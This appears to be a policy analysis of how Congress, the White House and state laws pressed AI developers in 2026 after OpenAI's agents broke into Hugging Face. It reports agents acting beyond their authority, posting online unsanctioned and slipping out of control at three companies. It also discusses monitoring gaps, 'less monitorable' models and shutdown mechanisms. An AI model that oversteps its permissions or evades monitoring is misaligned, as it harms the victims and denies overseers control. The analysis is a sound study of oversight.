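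The letter's clearest result was OpenAI's disclosure to Casar and Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", which Reuters reported in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) says the company was working towards shutdown procedures that need no human. The breach itself probably prompted this work, because OpenAI had obvious reasons of its own to want a faster way to stop its agents. The announcement also came about five weeks after members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" law, but a switch that OpenAI controls is quite different from one the government can use against OpenAI's wishes.

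### Sanders's call for a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development and warned that if they did not act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will", according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026).

None of the developers is known to have paused. OpenAI had already taken two steps that looked a little like a pause. In an interview published on 28 July, Altman said the company had "paused training" after it detected the incident, but Casar and his colleagues had to ask which models he meant. In early August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. It released Astra on 3 September, 24 days after Sanders's letter. In late November Sanders was still calling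 for a pause, this time asking Congress to impose one.

The executive branch had stopped two models much faster that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations. These details come from a letter signed by five Democratic senators, including Warner, that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published on 3 August.

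Because the order had legal force, it did more than a request could and stopped people from using two finished models. But it did not achieve what Sanders wanted either, and nothing in the senators' account suggests that it stopped Anthropic from training new ones.

The five senators thought the administration's approach was too unpredictable. Among other things, they asked what legal authority it relied on when it told a developer, even informally, to change a model or risk a penalty. Here legislators were making the usual complaint about jawboning on behalf of the companies.

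### September's letters and the hearing

Because OpenAI had already published its report, the September letters focused on what it had left out and on newer evidence. Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He asked when OpenAI had learned of the posts and why it had not disclosed them. He also asked why, weeks after the breach, it had released Astra while acknowledging that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones.

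Hawley took up the subject as chair of the disaster-management subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", complained that the company had "redacted many important details" and set a deadline of 1 October. Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models.

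An OpenAI spokesperson responded to both men by saying that the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Google had responded to Schiff's 2019 letter in much the same way, by describing work it had already done.

Van Hollen's request also overlapped with existing arrangements. In April, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that both companies were working with federal agencies to give them access to new models with strong hacking skills. Van Hollen wanted more than model access, which does not reveal how a company tests its models or what has gone wrong internally. But if OpenAI later announces that agencies can examine its models, his letter will deserve only part of the credit.

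Hawley's inquiry had the most potential force, but unlike the chair of the committee's investigations subcommittee, he could not issue a subpoena alone. He would presumably need a committee vote or the agreement of Andy Kim, his subcommittee's senior Democrat. Kim might readily agree, since many Democrats were asking OpenAI similar questions.

His hearing was on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due, so senators had to question their witnesses without the company's documents unless it replied early. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) compared METR's position to that of someone investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs.

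He asked for much more transparency about the industry. He also asked that AI companies shift computing power away from automating AI research, work he thinks could lead to systems nobody can control. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share, which would cut the computing power for research by 80%.

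Kokotajlo also proposed judging whether companies had really slowed down by checking whether the trend of progress towards automated research bends downwards. This is better than counting announcements, but progress can also slow because the problems get harder, and outsiders would need the companies' own data to measure the trend.

In October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it had extended the monitoring of its own models, after outside researchers had tested its system and found gaps. This sequence suggests that the researchers, who had spent three weeks inside the company, had more influence on the change than any senator did.

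### Harms that outsiders can't see

Social media companies and AI developers both know things about their products that legislators don't. Instagram's research became public through a leak, and a trial revealed that very few teenagers used its break reminder. The Hugging Face break-in came to light sooner because the victim detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI did. When an agent breaks a rule inside its developer's own network, there is no outside company to report it. Blumenthal's letter cites a *Time* report that an OpenAI employee said related incidents had been happening internally for some time.

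AI developers have been more open than Meta was in some respects. OpenAI told the public about a drawback of Astra, that it was harder to monitor, whereas Meta never disclosed how few teenagers used its reminder. But OpenAI still decided what to publish and set the terms for the people checking its claims.

Parents could open Instagram to see whether a setting existed, and researchers could test the app with accounts posing as teenagers. But nobody outside an AI developer can check whether it has improved the monitoring of a model it has not released, so a senator will have trouble finding out whether the developer kept the promises it made in reply to a letter.

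### The cost of slowing down

A social network that ends night-time notifications loses some advertising revenue, but a developer that stops training new models risks losing its whole position to its rivals. C in the earlier inequality is therefore very large for the developer, and the threat of a law does little to offset it.

Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer $10 billion if it stopped alone, because its customers would move to competitors. If a law made its American competitors stop too, the pause might cost it only $3 billion. Even if the law were certain to pass otherwise, and pausing alone were certain to prevent it, the company would lose $10 billion to avoid losing $3 billion. It would pause alone only if that also prevented more than $7 billion in other losses. Threatening a law that binds everyone is therefore a poor way to make one company pause, though it might persuade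 a worried company to support the law.

The small number of leading companies should help, because four or five developers can watch each other and reach an agreement more easily than dozens can. Kokotajlo says that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but he does not think they have meaningfully done so. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also raise antitrust objections, as the drug makers' plan for a common price limit did in 1993.

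An American agreement or law would not bind Chinese developers. The letter from Gillibrand and her colleagues says that Chinese models are rapidly catching up, that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department's June order, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models refused to help with much of the work. Gillibrand and her colleagues used these facts to argue for predictable rules, but a company can use them to resist any rules at all. Social media companies had a weaker version of this defence, because their foreign rival TikTok had to follow American law to reach American teenagers.

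### Executives who ask for rules

In the same week as the September letters, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for regulation. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and a duty to report incidents. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, adds that OpenAI favoured global standards, even if they slowed the technology.

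The threat of a law puts pressure on a company only if the law Congress might pass is stricter than the one the company wants. If OpenAI would welcome a law, L is negative for that law, and the company has no reason to make concessions to avoid it.

Altman's record gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI would accept a strict law. OpenAI could say that it already commissions independent assessments, because it invited METR and Redwood Research to study the breach. A law that let developers set the terms of each assessment would require little more of OpenAI, but one that gave assessors the right to see everything would have changed what happened in August.

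In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups shared the worry that the talks would let the industry police itself. Anthropic's doubts show that developers, too, disagree about regulation, although a company can have commercial reasons to prefer a different bill.

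### Staff who speak in public

Employees of AI developers criticise the industry openly and in numbers, whereas Frances Haugen was a rare exception at Facebook. In August more than 1,300 technology workers signed a letter asking governments to regulate the pace and safety of AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, said he was resigning because the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies described their colleagues' concerns to Axios.

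These statements seem to have influenced legislators. Hawley's letter cites three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill, and people familiar with it told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was its main motivation, although the Hugging Face breach had been public for seven weeks by then.

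Companies also have a direct reason to listen to their staff, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily join a competitor. Losing them is a larger part of R for Anthropic than losing a designer would be for Instagram. Employees can also describe a company's culture without taking any documents. But their opinions are weaker evidence than Haugen's files were, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay. The question senators asked in 2024 about how OpenAI treated employees who raised concerns may have been more useful than it looked, because Congress now gets much of its information from such employees.

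### Legislators pulling in opposite directions

Demands on content moderation reversed when control of the House changed, but AI developers face conflicting demands at the same time. Sanders wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to the company telling it to stop its alarmism about such models. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were still raising alarms in late November.

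Moreno's request is legally more delicate than Sanders's because it concerns what a company says rather than what it makes. Without a threat, a letter like Moreno's would most likely be lawful, as Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amazon was.

House leaders were not pressing hard either. Casar and 18 other Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, according to Common Dreams. In September Johnson told CNN that he favoured a "partnership" with those companies. With legislators this divided, a developer can nearly always find one who supports what it already wants to do.

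### How credible is the threat of a law?

Sanders threatened action by the Senate, and Blumenthal used his letter to argue for his own bill requiring independent audits. Both depended on the companies believing that Congress might legislate. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the publication Transformer describes three major proposals:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block a dangerous model
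- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause.

The other two would give the government the same blocking power, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. L would probably be smallest under the FRONTIER Act, but even there a developer could lose a great deal if the government blocked its main model. None of the bills is law, and a developer has good reasons to expect that none will be soon. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. In September, insiders saw the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill as the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the November elections, and the elections passed without a law. In late November, Senator Brian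 Schatz was attacking colleagues who wanted to "take this up next year". ABC News notes that Congress did little with a 2024 plan from a bipartisan Senate group, which had recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards. Even with chief executives asking for rules, President Trump and Congress were "not rushing to act", according to the headline of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

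The delay before a law takes effect also weakens the threat. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. A developer that shares his forecast would expect the rules to arrive after much of the race was over, and would have little reason to make concessions now to avoid them.

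One company's good behaviour also does little to prevent a law, so Δp is small for each company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted within about two weeks that their models had gone out of control, and if any one of them has another serious incident, Congress may regulate them all.

The threat of legislation seems to affect what companies say. OpenAI told congressional offices in September that it would work with them on safety legislation, and its main concession to the House Democrats was on shutdown, the subject of a bill members had already proposed. But nobody has shown that the threat led a developer to give up anything valuable.

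A subpoena is a more immediate prospect. House Democrats won a majority in November and will take control in January 2027. Before the election, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were promoting a special committee on AI with subpoena power, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may resist because they would lose influence, but those committees could demand the same records themselves. OpenAI could decline to give Casar the logs because he had no way to compel it, but a House committee could take a refusal to court.

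## Turning a voluntary AI promise into one that can be enforced

A subpoena can force OpenAI to hand over its logs, but it can't make the company keep a promise about how it will test its next model. Enforcing that promise requires a way to detect violations and the power to punish them. American and European law already provide some of that power.

### When a broken promise becomes a false claim

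The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A company can stay silent about privacy or safety, but if it makes a false claim that matters to consumers, the FTC can bring a case.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private while repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine. It accepted an order that barred misleading claims about privacy and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years, and the order became final in 2012. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year.

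The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for violating an order. Facebook's original claims therefore cost it little, and the large penalty came eight years later, for violating the order that followed. The outside assessments did not help much. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook had hired, reported that the privacy controls were working, even though its assessment covered the period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data.

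Deception law covers only some AI promises. A developer that sincerely promises to hire an auditor and later changes its mind may not have deceived anyone, just as an executive who drops a promise made at a hearing has not committed perjury. A claim about current practice, such as "We monitor every training run," is easier to enforce because it is true or false when the company publishes it. The claim also has to matter to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot by how well its developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

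State attorneys general enforce similar laws and have used them against Meta. Companies that sell shares must also avoid misleading investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to disclose such risks frankly.

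### Laws that hold a developer to its own safety plan

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn some promises into legal duties. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models and stricter duties for providers of the most powerful ones.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
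|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| Reporting incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

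SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks or about whether the developer is following its plan. California can enforce this ban without showing that consumers cared about the claim, which closes a gap in deception law.

However, developers write their own plans and can weaken them if they publish the new version and their reasons. The law therefore punishes a company for departing from its plan but not for having a poor one. SB 53 also defines most reportable incidents by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, so the break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, may not have been reportable.

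The state penalties are small for companies of this size. If following its plan would delay a model by a month and cost a developer $100 million, ten separate violations in California would cost it at most $10 million. Under the European law, by contrast, a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $900 million.

European and foreign companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest defence against a fine. The main gap is that the Act covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only in its own tests, like the unreleased one that OpenAI shut down in July.

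Congress could also override the state laws. Senators rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1 (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), but the administration has raised the idea again. An earlier presidential order created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others asked senators to let states go further than any federal standard. They also wanted the government to set the standards instead of the companies, which is not the case under SB 53.

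### Government contracts

A government agency can write a safety promise into a contract. If the company breaks the promise, the agency can end the contract. A company that knowingly lies to get paid can also owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The promise lasts only as long as the contract and covers only what the agency wants protected.

The Defense Department, Anthropic's largest potential customer, has used its buying power to try to weaken a safeguard. It demanded to use Anthropic's models without restrictions, including for surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After a dispute, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), punishing it for keeping its restrictions.

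### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and label AI-generated images and sound.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for finding flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, based on what each company had published up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

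The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores they describe fit only the lower figure. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but eight of them did not make models that produce either, and most of those eight passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

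A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it would score badly. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing security details can help thieves. But at least one company met each indicator on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

A high score has limits too, because companies earn points for describing a practice, whether or not it works. About a year and a half after the study's cut-off, agents belonging to OpenAI, the top scorer, broke into Hugging Face. The study was not designed to predict this, but a legislator should not treat 83% as a safety rating.

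The scores also don't show what the commitments changed, because that would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House wanted. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and allow public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing.

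### The testing plan that became voluntary

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing a model to other trusted partners, so even one day's access would be within the limit. The order also ruled out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval.

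Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal allege that the original plan was much stricter. Li (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes in detail their October letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. The senators wrote that in May the Office of the National Cyber Director had drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. Under that draft, the government could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks.

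Citing press reports, they alleged that the plan became voluntary and covered fewer models after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. They also alleged that officials cut a 90-day window to 30 days after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk took their concerns to Trump.

Other reporting supports parts of this. The Miami Herald reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped them, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set a 90-day period. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

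It seems clear that the plan shrank and that companies lobbied against it. It is less certain that the lobbying caused the change, because Trump already opposed heavy regulation. The order's opening section criticises "overly burdensome regulation", and in September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The companies also had a reasonable objection, since the two stages would have added up to 135 days, a long delay for a product that rivals may overtake within months.

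The senators asked for records of meetings, successive drafts, and replies to a 31-question survey that the cyber director's office had reportedly sent to companies. The drafts and replies would be the best evidence because they would show whether officials removed a requirement soon after a company objected to it. The letter set a deadline of 19 October, but the officials did not have to comply.

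The framework was harder to examine than the order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle the framework, but the government did not publish it. Advocates called for its release on 9 September in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still secret on 6 October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). While it remains secret, outsiders cannot check whether companies are following it.

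The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had complained in June that companies could ignore the process whenever it became inconvenient.

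Refusing voluntary testing might be riskier than she suggested. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's intervention led Anthropic to switch off two models. That gives developers a reason to cooperate, because the government can act without their consent. But outsiders cannot tell how much this threat influences developers, and the next administration may use it differently.

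### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, "super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed.

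Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
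- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

These promises respond to real failures, including the summer's incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord is also a joint promise, which makes it easier for each company to spend on safety without losing ground to the others.

The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, though, and none of the four layers gives the government or the public a role. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. When reporters asked why anyone should trust them to do so, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

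A moral obligation has some force because a company that publicly breaks its word may lose customers or staff. But the same kind of risk did not stop Ring from bringing back police requests for footage.

Five of the six signatories had also made the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71% in the study by Wang and colleagues. The new promises are narrower, so the companies may find them easier to keep. If no evidence is published, it may also be easier for the companies to say they have kept them.

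The companies presented the accord as a beginning. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said it was meant to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", and that it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start". Sacks was more satisfied and credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

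The accord left room for later laws, but it also gave opponents of legislation something to cite. Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" that day and did not commit to a bill. In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz blocked a Democratic bill with mandatory standards. He gave reasons other than the accord, including the power the bill would give the Commerce Department and the need to deal with differing state laws. The accord therefore looks like pre-emptive self-regulation, but even without it, the bill probably would not have passed.

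The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes that they remain voluntary.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team | Little, unless the company describes it |
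| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Whether the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap and its dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the company says it met |

The dates are an improvement on the September text. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that "aims" to hold a meeting does not break its promise if the meeting never happens.

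The accord could still acquire legal force by accident. If a company advertises that an independent auditor has found its controls effective, it is making a factual claim that regulators could pursue if it were false. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force, so he is well placed to know what the companies have promised. But the administration calls the accord historic and may not be eager to sue over it.

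### What a letter or hearing would have to ask for

Legislators can't make the accord binding by writing about it, but they can ask for things that make a broken promise visible. The September letters to OpenAI mostly asked for information about past events. A request about future conduct needs more detail:

| Part of the request | Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Named action | Strengthen independent auditing | Give the auditor the logs of all internal agent tests since July 2026 |
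| Date | As soon as possible | By 31 March 2027 |
| Published evidence | Describe your progress | Publish the auditor's contract and findings, marking each redaction |
| Outside verification | Confirm that you have complied | Let the auditor publish its conclusions without the company's approval |
| Follow-up | None | Call the auditor to a hearing on 20 April |

An audit's scope matters as much as its independence. An auditor with as little access as OpenAI's outside investigators had in August could truthfully report no problems while missing most of what happened. Legislators should ask which models, dates and records the auditor could see, and what the company refused to show it.

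A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and PwC's report on Facebook is a warning even if PwC was acting in good faith. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states can take concerns to the attorneys general. Legislators could ask AI developers to send each audit report to a federal agency when it goes to the board, so that a company could not keep a bad report to itself even though it would still pay for the audit.

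Legislators should also ask for statements of present fact, such as which training runs a company did not monitor last month. That question has a true answer when it is asked, whereas a company can sincerely promise to monitor its training runs and later drop the promise. The criminal ban on lying to congressional investigations may not cover a reply to a letter that a member sends alone, so a committee chair should sign the letter where possible.

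Answers should be due about two weeks before any hearing so that independent experts can study them first. Senator Josh Hawley's deadline fell the day after the hearing.

Follow-up matters because companies rarely announce that they have weakened a protection. A committee could ask each developer to give 30 days' public notice before it drops or loosens a commitment, and could ask the same questions every six months. Staff could check the new answers against a list of past ones in a few hours, which is much less work than a new investigation.

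Companies can still refuse. Markey's requests to Ring were specific, and Ring refused most of them. Developers can also object to publishing logs on security grounds, though giving an agency or committee a confidential copy would mostly meet that objection. Legislators would at least learn from a refusal which promises the company won't let anyone check, and they could put those requirements into a bill first. As early as 31 December, a committee could ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.
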